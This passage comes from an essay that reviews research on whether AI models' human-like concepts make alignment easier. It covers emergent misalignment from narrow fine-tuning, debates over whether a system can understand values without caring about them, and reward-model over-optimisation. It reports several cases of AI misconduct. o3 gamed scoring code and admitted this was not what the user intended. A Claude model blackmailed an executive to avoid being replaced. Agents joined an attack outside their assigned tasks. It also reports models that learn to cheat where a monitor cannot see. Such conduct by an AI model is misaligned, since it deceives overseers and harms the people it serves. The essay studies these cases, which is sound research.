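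This fits the argument that training needs little information to select a concept the model already has, since picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which gave the model only a score for each answer and no examples of bad advice. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because a representation of it already exists. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

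*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. But Wang and colleagues got much the same result from a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, so erosion can't be the full explanation.

### Evidence that the concept came first

If fine-tuning selects a concept the model already has, separate fine-tunes should change the model in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the components that contribute most to misaligned answers in several fine-tunes, and found three of the top five in the same places every time.

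Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the concept before any bad training. He had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model read the same answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful. The difference in the model's activity gave him a small set of directions for recklessness, which were similar across four unrelated subjects.

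When Nadaf blocked these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. When he added them to the model before fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. Models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice also moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

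This is one researcher's study of one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have prevented most of the learning, not just the spread. Nadaf also found that insecure code presented as educational led to slightly more misaligned answers than the same code without that framing, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found in larger models.

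Other evidence supports this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open models and traced them to web pages about subjects such as villains and domination. So training seems to select a concept that models share with people, learned from human stories about bad people. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same material did. A model may need to see the character answering a user, as the model itself does, before adopting it.

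Researchers still disagree about how stable these results are. Nadaf notes that only 20% of answers were misaligned on the eight questions Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% on a broader set of 48. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on trivial features of the training data, and saw only limited evidence of consistent changes inside the models.

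### The same effect with good conduct

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether good conduct spreads too, using Mistral 7B, a small open model. They first trained it to be helpful with no regard for safety, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good answers to a single kind of harmful request, for help with either harassment or something illegal.

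The training made the copies safer on requests well beyond the examples. Even the copy that improved least gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test. The copies also did better on kinds of request that the researchers had deliberately removed from the training data.

The copies appear to have learned more than to refuse more often. To check this, Del Pinal and colleagues had written the good answers according to four outlooks: consequentialism (judge actions by their results), Kantian duty, virtue ethics and obedience to humans. They then asked each copy whether it agreed with statements typical of each outlook. Copies trained on consequentialist answers about harassment or crime became more consequentialist in general, and those trained on Kantian answers became more Kantian. A habit of refusing wouldn't explain these shifts. The evidence for virtue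 ethics is weaker because the model leaned that way before this training.

Obedience carried over least clearly, and copies trained on obedience were also the least safe after training on a broad range of examples. This could matter to developers who want an AI system to defer to people rather than hold its own moral views, though results from one small model are weak evidence. The reason may be that human writing contains fewer admirable characters who are purely obedient. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that an ethical outlook generalises poorly when pretraining hasn't given the model a solid representation of it, but they didn't measure those representations.

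Repairing a misaligned model can be quick too. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. After 35 steps of four examples each, it gave almost no misaligned answers, even when the correct answers were about health rather than code. *An Emergent Mirage* reports, however, that quick recovery in its own experiments was largely an effect of the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could swing repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

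### How training picks the wrong concept

These experiments support the claim that shared concepts make values easier to target. A few hundred or a few thousand examples can change conduct across many subjects, which would be hard to explain if the model had to build a new concept each time. They also support Carlsmith's view that concepts from pretraining are likely to shape what a model becomes. (Whether a model that has adopted a character really *cares* about what the character cares about is a separate question.)

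The original experiment trained a model to write insecure code, and the model took on a broadly bad persona that nobody had intended. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a result by Soligo and colleagues that helps to explain this, which is that the broad persona is easier for the model to learn. "Be a bad character" is one stored concept, while "give bad advice about cars but behave well otherwise" is a concept plus an exception. A developer who wants the exception has to supply data that teaches it.

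Small differences in the data can also lead to different targets. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Advice that was obviously bad tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. None of the ten features corresponds exactly to "misaligned", so training probably selects a mixture of nearby concepts. The same may be true of good conduct. A manufacturer that trains its robot on examples of kindness might get kindness mixed with politeness and a wish to avoid complaints.

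It doesn't take much bad data to cause misalignment. In the experiments with health advice, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% were wrong, while the models still passed every test of their behaviour. Subtly wrong answers also did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and raters are more likely to miss them.

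Giving a model better concepts in advance doesn't seem to stop bad fine-tuning from making it misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems behaved better at first, but fine-tuning on bad advice still made them misaligned. Later good training may not fully undo the damage either. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found such training can leave misalignment that general tests miss but that still appears on prompts resembling the bad data.

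The closest experiment to the robot and its raters comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained models on real programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Passing the tests was the proxy for the value, which was writing a working program. The models learned to cheat. They scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they became more prone to deceive and to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active than before. The models must have had a good concept of a working program, but the training rewarded passing the tests instead.

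## Can a model understand human values without caring about them?

The oldest objection to the argument from shared concepts is that a system can understand what people value without caring about it. For example, a model can have a good concept of a working program and still cheat on a programming test. The objection is right that finding human values among a model's concepts is weak evidence that the model will act on them. But its best-known version treats knowledge and goals as separate parts of a system, and in language models the two seem to overlap.

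In this debate, the household robot "cares" about the guests if what happens to them affects what it does, even when nobody would reward it for that. Caring in this sense doesn't require feelings.

### What a thief has to know

Suppose one household robot aims to keep the guests safe and happy, another aims for high marks from its raters, and a third aims to steal the silver. All three need to know what people value. The thief has to predict which spoons the host would miss, which guest would worry about a closed door, and which excuse would sound considerate. A researcher who found an excellent concept of harm inside one of these robots would learn that it was capable, but almost nothing about which aim it had.

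The objection is that an accurate model of human values helps with almost any goal in a world full of people, so a capable system will probably have one whether or not it shares those values. Because finding such a model is equally likely in either case, it isn't evidence for or against the system sharing them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the same point with an analogy in its technical agenda, quoted in Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to lead to children, but they feel no obligation to serve that purpose and haven't turned against contraception.

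Carlsmith's contrast between evolution and AI training shows a weakness in the analogy between them. Our ancestors lacked the relevant concepts when evolution shaped their behavior, but a language model already has them when fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning can therefore use those concepts, though it may not.

### How much the evidence should change our minds

Some invented numbers make the objection precise. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that a future system will understand human values and care about them, a 40% chance that it will understand them without caring, and a 30% chance that it won't understand them. Researchers then find what look like human value concepts inside it. The chance of this finding is 90% in each of the first two cases and 20% in the third, since tests can mislead, as with the "animal" dimension that also responded to cages.

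Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(h)\,P(e\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(e\mid h')}.$$

| The system | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grasps human values and is moved by them | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 39% |
| grasps them and is not moved | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 52% |
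| does not grasp them | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 9% |

If only the first kind of system counts as aligned, the chance of misalignment has fallen from 70% to 61%, so it is reasonable to feel somewhat reassured that models understand us. But the whole improvement comes from ignorance becoming less likely. The odds between the first two rows are still 3 to 4, as they were before the discovery. Even conclusive proof that the system grasped human values would only raise the first row to 3/7, or about 43%.

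People who disagree with the pessimists can question two of these inputs. They can argue that 3 to 4 is the wrong starting point, because training makes understanding without caring unlikely, or that some discoveries about a concept, such as that the model uses it to choose its actions, are more likely in a system that cares.

### The genie and the burning building

The objection grew out of stories about wishes. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man uses a wish-granting machine, the Outcome Pump, to try to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. His wish specifies only her distance from the building, which could increase in many ways that would kill her. The machine has a regret button for such cases, and it treats any future in which the user presses the button as very bad. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. Because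 he never pressed it, the machine does not count this outcome as bad.

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, argued in 2013 that a machine could understand what its user meant and still not act on it, which he summarized as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering the view that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what the user meant. He argued that programmers write the system's first goal when neither they nor the system understand human values well. By the time the system is clever enough to understand what they meant, it is already pursuing what they wrote. They can't fix this by instructing it to adopt human values once it understands them, because they would first have to spell out in code what counts as doing so.

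Barnett points out that Bensinger worried a machine would follow its stated goal too faithfully, against its programmers' intentions. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence with the goal of making humans happy would put everyone on a dopamine drip. It would listen to the protests and understand that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake, but it would not change its behaviour.

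### What GPT-4 did to the old argument

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. In an essay, Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before. Many people misread Barnett as claiming the researchers had thought AI systems would never understand human values, but Barnett explicitly denies claiming this.

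The argument distinguishes between understanding human values, specifying them, and caring about them. A system *understands* human values if the information is somewhere inside it. People can *specify* those values if they can query something about any outcome and get a judgement roughly as good as an ordinary person's. Understanding doesn't give people a specification, because a system that understands perfectly could lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, so Barnett thinks it is well on the way to solving the specification problem. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

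MIRI's researchers had treated specification as hard. Barnett quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares showed Mickey Mouse ordering an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, and Soares called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI.

Most of those who replied denied that specification had been the main difficulty. Soares recalled earlier writers saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some people and work out what they value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". He had also long held that most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at anything at all. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay about wishes. According to reviewers of Barnett's essay, he says in the note that the story isn't a parable about AI and that its point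 is only about how much information human values contain. One reviewer finds this implausible. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected language ability like GPT-4's to arrive so early.

Barnett has the stronger historical argument, at least on timing. Bensinger's genie acquires its goal before it understands anything, whereas a developer fine-tuning a language model can ask the model whether an outcome is good and use the answer in training. Barnett later restated the claim more simply, saying that general-purpose language models usually do what people mean rather than pursuing a literal instruction to absurd lengths, as the old stories predicted. But this doesn't solve the third problem, because a specification is only useful if training can make a system act on it.

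Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book depends on that last step. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply by critics, the book argues that once AI systems with inhuman drives are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those drives. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, says the book presents loss of control as the default outcome. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky's pessimism has hardly changed since 2022.

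The critics complain that the book offers analogies, such as the one with evolution, instead of a theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of the claim that a model "understands but doesn't care." That claim is consistent with any amount of understanding, and can be consistent with a great deal of good behaviour, since the system might be behaving well for some other reason. It is a good warning against inferring that a model cares about human values because it understands them. To use it as a prediction, its defenders need to say what they expect to see.

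### A network without a goal slot

The optimists' most developed answer is that the objection misdescribes how networks work. The objection seems to depend on a network having separate places for knowledge and for a goal, so that training could teach it human values while giving it any goal at all. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) deny that networks have such a "goal slot".

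They mainly dispute an argument that Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals later. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest systems, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

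Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning fails elsewhere. Suppose we train a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so a vast number of functions fit all the examples, and almost all of them get the other problems wrong. If we judged by counting functions, we would expect the network almost never to learn to add, yet it does learn to solve new problems. Researchers have found networks that memorise the examples and fail to generalise very close to ones that do generalise, but ordinary training avoids them. Training doesn't pick among the possible functions at random, so counting them shows little about what a network will learn.

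They then attack the picture of a mind that makes the counting argument attractive, in which knowledge is kept ready for any possible goal. Such a system would have to store a lot of information that its task never needed. Training a whole network for its task is more efficient, so it should produce a network in which knowledge and behaviour are mixed together. On the view they call *goal reductionism*, a goal is just a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour. If training gives a robot the habit of putting guests first in a wide range of situations, then on this view there is no further fact about what it "really" wants.

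This is a strong reply when applied to human values. If a robot's concept of harm were only knowledge, the robot would use it when someone asked about harm and not otherwise. But fine-tuning adjusts the same network that holds the concept. If the robot uses that concept every time it chooses what to say or do, and would choose differently without it, then the concept is part of what motivates it. The robot then does more than understand harm, just as someone who always stops to help strangers does more than understand that they need help.

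Belrose and Pope also doubt that an explicit goal inside a system would lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the safest. They argue that a more powerful search would find plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's administrators. This is a good argument against scheming, but the program would still fail to get the patient treated.

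Two problems remain. First, the objection doesn't need goals to be random. As in the example of the robot with raters, training can systematically favour approval over welfare, even if counting arguments fail. The second problem is the standard of success. In response to Fodor's claim that natural selection can't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at little black dots, Belrose and Pope say that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet. That is true of frogs in ponds, but a frog that aims at black dots will also swallow a pellet. People who worry about AI are mostly worried about similar cases, in which a system that behaved well in familiar situations behaves badly in a new one because it had the wrong goal.

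Goal reductionism, the view that goals are patterns of behaviour, also gives no reason to dismiss evidence that a model's actions don't match its judgements. On this view, "knows but doesn't care" is a fair description of a model that condemns cheating in conversation but cheats on tests, because it describes how the model behaves.

### Whether a moral judgement supplies its own motive

Philosophers have debated whether a similar gap can exist in people. *Motivational internalists* hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least slightly motivated not to do it. *Externalists* hold that the judgement and the motive are separate, so there could be an *amoralist* who knows that stealing is wrong and feels no reluctance to steal.

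Psychopathy is the usual test case, because people with this condition show little guilt or sympathy but can often talk fluently about right and wrong. Research on offenders in the 1990s suggested that their understanding was faulty, because those with high psychopathy scores tended not to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as the rule against talking in class. But they may have been calling everything seriously wrong to make a good impression. Later researchers removed that incentive by telling prisoners how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores then sorted the list about as well as the others. Other research found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people do.

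This evidence somewhat favors externalism but doesn't settle the matter. Psychopaths may have weak moral motives rather than none. An internalist can also say that someone who is entirely unmoved isn't judging the act wrong, only reporting that other people call it wrong.

Internalists can make the same argument about language models. If internalism is true, a robot that calls theft wrong and then steals the silver has never made a moral judgement and has only accurately reported what its owner would think. But the robot steals the silver whether or not internalism is true, so the philosophical dispute can't settle the question of safety.

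Psychopathy is more useful as a warning about where motives come from. Most people who realise that an act would hurt someone are at least a little reluctant to do it, but that reluctance may come from their social instincts and upbringing. A network gets its understanding from text, and if it has anything like reluctance, that must come from its training as well.

### What o3 answered about its own cheating

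METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is the clearest evidence that current methods can produce models that understand human values without caring about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave models automatically scored tasks in software and AI research. Several models, especially OpenAI's o3, sometimes got high scores by exploiting the scoring code.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had already computed the correct result for comparison, so o3 wrote code that found this stored result and returned it. The code also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the real running time. As a result, the program seemed correct and almost infinitely fast.

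METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so those cases may have been honest misunderstandings. But on many tasks it seemed to recognise that it was cheating.

METR tested whether different instructions would stop o3 from cheating on another task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

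However, o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs in METR's broader set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in the AI research tasks, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function in those. The model may also have treated some tasks as games in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge, and METR concedes that even the version with "real" consequences probably looked contrived. Prompts can also matter more than they did in METR's tests. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that behaviour resembling cheating varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

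Asking a model afterwards about the user's intention also directs its attention to that intention, which o3 might not have been considering when it wrote the code. But METR worked with OpenAI to examine some of o3's private reasoning, and the flagged examples contained explicit reasoning about the exploits. Inattention is also a poor explanation for ignoring an instruction not to cheat.

METR had also paid human programmers to attempt its tasks, with money for high scores, and knew of just one who had cheated in a similar way, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. The contrast with o3 suggests that people who understand what a user wants usually have some motive to provide it, and that training had not reliably given o3 the same motive.

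METR's explanation fits Belrose and Pope's picture of a network better than the genie picture. Developers train a model to follow users' intentions in some situations and to get high scores in others, and METR's tasks probably resembled the second group. The resulting model would behave differently in different situations without needing a secret goal. Its concept of the user's intention might influence its conversation far more than its code. Similarly, the household robot would explain the house rules considerately but ignore them whenever it was being scored.

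Barnett's distinction matters here too. Because o3 could identify its own cheating, people had a usable specification of the right behaviour. METR considers training a model on such verdicts, but notes that cheating persisted in models from several developers who had strong commercial reasons to remove it. It also warns that a model punished whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

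More capable models can still understand what people want without acting on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents joined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

There is also evidence that concepts learned from people can do more than supply knowledge. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts of 171 emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and recorded its internal activity as it read them back. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions,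 which left one direction for each.

The directions were arranged in a way people would recognise. Fear lay near anxiety, and joy pointed away from sadness. The main axis along which they varied ran from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sofroniew and colleagues note that this arrangement is unsurprising, since even a simple model of word meanings might show it. The directions also responded to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken a painkiller, raising only the dose to a dangerous level made the "afraid" direction more active.

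The researchers then tested whether these concepts affect what the model chooses. They asked it to pick between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud the elderly scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to rate higher, and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate lower. To test whether the directions influenced these choices, the researchers added them to the model's activity while it read some of the options. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

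A more worrying test used a scenario from Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, which gave models some freedom to act and a reason to harm their employer. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and can learn from the emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with another system. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the work by Sofroniew and colleagues, reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

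Blackmail is an example of using knowledge of human values as a thief would. To threaten the executive effectively, the model has to understand that he values his marriage and his reputation.

But something besides that knowledge was influencing the model. The "desperate" direction became active when the model read the executive's anxious emails, and again when it reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail. Adding more of this direction made blackmail more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, adding "desperate" increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed composed even while the added desperation was making it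 cheat.

These results count against the idea that a model draws on its concepts of human life only when they serve its goals. The concept that the model uses to understand a desperate man also affects what it does when its own situation resembles his. The results are stronger evidence than Usama and Chang's deletion experiment, in which removing information about correctness barely changed models' answers, because here the researchers changed a concept and the model's behavior changed too. They support the optimists' claim that training mixes knowledge with conduct.

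These results don't support the hope that the mixture will be a good one. Human stories contain calm people and desperate ones, and the same mechanism that might make a model kind can make it a blackmailer. Evidence that emotion concepts affect a model's behavior also isn't evidence that values do, since a calm person can be selfish and a desperate one scrupulous. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper that draws on Aristotle, distinguishes what this research found from character, a lasting disposition. Sofroniew and colleagues' results fit that distinction, since the directions they found track whichever emotion is relevant at the moment rather than a continuing state of the assistant.

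### An experiment that could separate the two views

The natural next step is to repeat Sofroniew and colleagues' work on "desperate" with the concept "wrong". Researchers would first find the direction that a model uses when it answers questions about whether an act is wrong. They would then strengthen or remove that direction while the model worked on tasks in which it could gain by cheating.

If the model's judgement of right and wrong influences its behaviour, removing the direction that represents this judgement should make cheating more common, and strengthening it should make cheating rarer, even in tasks unlike those used in fine-tuning. If the model understands right and wrong without caring about them, removing the direction should make its answers about them worse but leave its behaviour unchanged. The researchers would also have to strengthen and remove the concept of being watched,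 to distinguish a model that avoids cheating because it expects to be caught from one that avoids it because cheating is wrong.

This experiment could change the odds between the first two rows of the earlier table, which finding the concept could not. Suppose the system's conduct has an 80% chance of shifting as predicted if the system is moved by human values and a 20% chance if it is not, whether or not it grasps them. The chance that the system both grasps human values and is moved by them would then rise from 39% to 72% if its conduct shifted, and fall to about 14% if it didn't.

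An easier experiment would be to fine-tune a model only on judging other people's conduct, then check whether its own conduct improved. If training shapes knowledge and conduct together, the model should behave somewhat better. If the two are separate, it should judge conduct better but cheat as often as before.

Either experiment could produce different results in different settings. METR's findings suggest that a model's concept of wrongdoing could strongly affect how it talks to users but barely affect how it handles a scored task. If so, developers would have to ask whether a model cares about human values in each kind of setting.

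## Would shared concepts hold up under strong optimisation and superhuman ability?

The argument's fifth premise is that a model's goals stay attached to human concepts as the model becomes more capable. The premise could fail in two ways. A more capable system searches harder for whatever scores best by its own concept, and that search tends to find the cases where its concept and ours differ. It may also develop concepts that people don't have. Experiments give good reason to worry about the first problem. There is much less evidence on the second, and the best of it comes from chess.

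### Why a search finds the disagreements

Suppose the household robot's concept of a successful dinner agrees with its owner's on all but one in 10,000 of the plans it could consider. The exceptions are plans that the robot rates extremely highly but the owner would hate, such as putting a sedative in the soup so that nobody complains. If the robot considers ten plans and picks the one it rates highest, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding an exception. If it considers 10,000 plans, the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. The longer search makes the robot far more dangerous, even though its concept hasn't changed.

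Underrating a good plan does little harm. If the robot makes this mistake with one good plan in 10,000, it serves a slightly worse dinner. Most studies of shared concepts measure how often models agree with people on ordinary cases. A high rate of agreement is therefore a poor guide to what happens under strong optimisation, where it matters more whether the errors are among the options that the model rates highest.

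### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

The first clear examples came from image classifiers. Researchers found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Such pictures are called *adversarial examples*. One remedy, *adversarial training*, creates these pictures during training and teaches the network to label them correctly.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite failure to adversarial examples, which look unchanged to people but not to the network. A *model metamer* is an input that the network treats as equivalent to a natural picture or sound, whether or not people do. To make one, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted it until the activity at a chosen stage of the network almost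 exactly matched the activity produced by a real photograph. Later stages depend only on earlier ones, so the rest of the network responded as it would to the photograph and gave the adjusted noise the same label.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early stages but little better than guessing with those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. All ten standard vision networks showed this pattern, as did two speech-recognition networks. It persisted in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely less on texture. Some of these networks were among the best available at predicting brain activity.

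Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still much harder than real photographs. But among adversarially trained networks, those that better resisted adversarial examples did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. So a developer who makes a network resist adversarial examples can't assume that people will recognise its metamers.

When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Feather and colleagues infer that each network has peculiarities of its own that its task doesn't require. This limits the first premise, because networks that agree about photographs can disagree completely about an input built to make one of them respond as it would to a photograph. It is also mildly encouraging, because if robots from different makers have different blind spots, one robot's network could reject a plan that exploits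 a flaw in another's.

These networks are old, and the results may not carry over to the largest current models. The fine-tuning by Muttenthaler and colleagues helped with photographs chosen to fool machines, but a fixed set of photographs is a milder test than a search for the worst input. *MAME* describes a newer method that uses people's perceptual responses to guide the search for metamers.

People have metamers too, such as different mixtures of light that look the same colour. Any two imperfect observers will disagree somewhere. Most of these disagreements never matter, because nobody comes across them by chance.

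### A measured law of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimisation a slightly wrong concept can withstand in language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large *reward model*, a network that scores answers, in place of a human judge. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and used the large reward model to score the results.

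The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n selection*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The larger $n$ is, the further the chosen answers move from what the model would normally write. A standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the judge's average score, measured from the starting model's average, followed the formula

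$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ determines how quickly it starts to do harm. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 5$. It falls back to zero at $d = 10$, and beyond that people would have been better off with the original model.

| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from | True reward |
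|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are illustrative, and nobody could reach the lower rows by generating answers and choosing among them. The largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the rest, so it does more than fit the data they had already seen.

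Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn higher scores, can go much further, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Its formula is $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Reinforcement learning reached the same gain, and the same harm, at a larger distance $d$ than best-of-n did, so $d$ isn't a fair way to compare the two methods.

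Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that the proxy rates 4 points above average will then really be 2 points above average, and one rated 10 points above will be 5 above. More optimisation always helps, but only half as much as the proxy's score suggests. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must have learned a rule that stops working outside its training data. For instance, that data might include only cases in which longer answers were better, so the proxy goes on rewarding length even when answers become tedious. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to failures of this kind.

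The experiment gives some support to the argument from shared concepts. As the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ shrank smoothly, so a proxy that had learned the judge's preferences better could withstand more optimisation. In most other respects, though, the experiment was easier than practice would be. The judge and the proxies had the same basic design. The judge was also right by definition, whereas human judges also approve of things that only look good. The language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warn that the law may not hold for models that can.

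### Newer tests of the law

Over-optimisation also happens when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This suggests that removing one known flaw from a proxy may only redirect the optimisation to another flaw.

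More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons when the model may move no further than a divergence of $K$ from its starting point:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

While $K$ is smaller than $\ln M$, moving further improves the model. After that, the comparisons provide no more guidance, and further optimisation only exploits the proxy's errors. Doubling the largest possible gain would require raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

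The derivation assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about the quality of any others. Shared concepts should make that assumption false, because a model with concepts for what the judge cares about could predict the quality of answers nobody had compared. But in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which used proxies built on pretrained language models and tested them on new questions, the best gain still followed the predicted slow curve closely as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. A pretrained model's concepts may raise the whole curve, but they did not make it noticeably steeper.

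The exact formula may not be reliable, since a curve based on $\ln M$ without the square root fitted the smallest proxies about equally well. The judge was again a network, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model to write better ones.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping near the peak, or by using several proxies with different flaws. (Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that combining reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.) But to find the peak, someone has to be able to tell when the true reward has started to fall. In these experiments, the judge could score every answer. The robot's owner can score a dinner he understands, but not a plan whose effects only the robot can foresee.

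### Clearer concepts, then stranger ones

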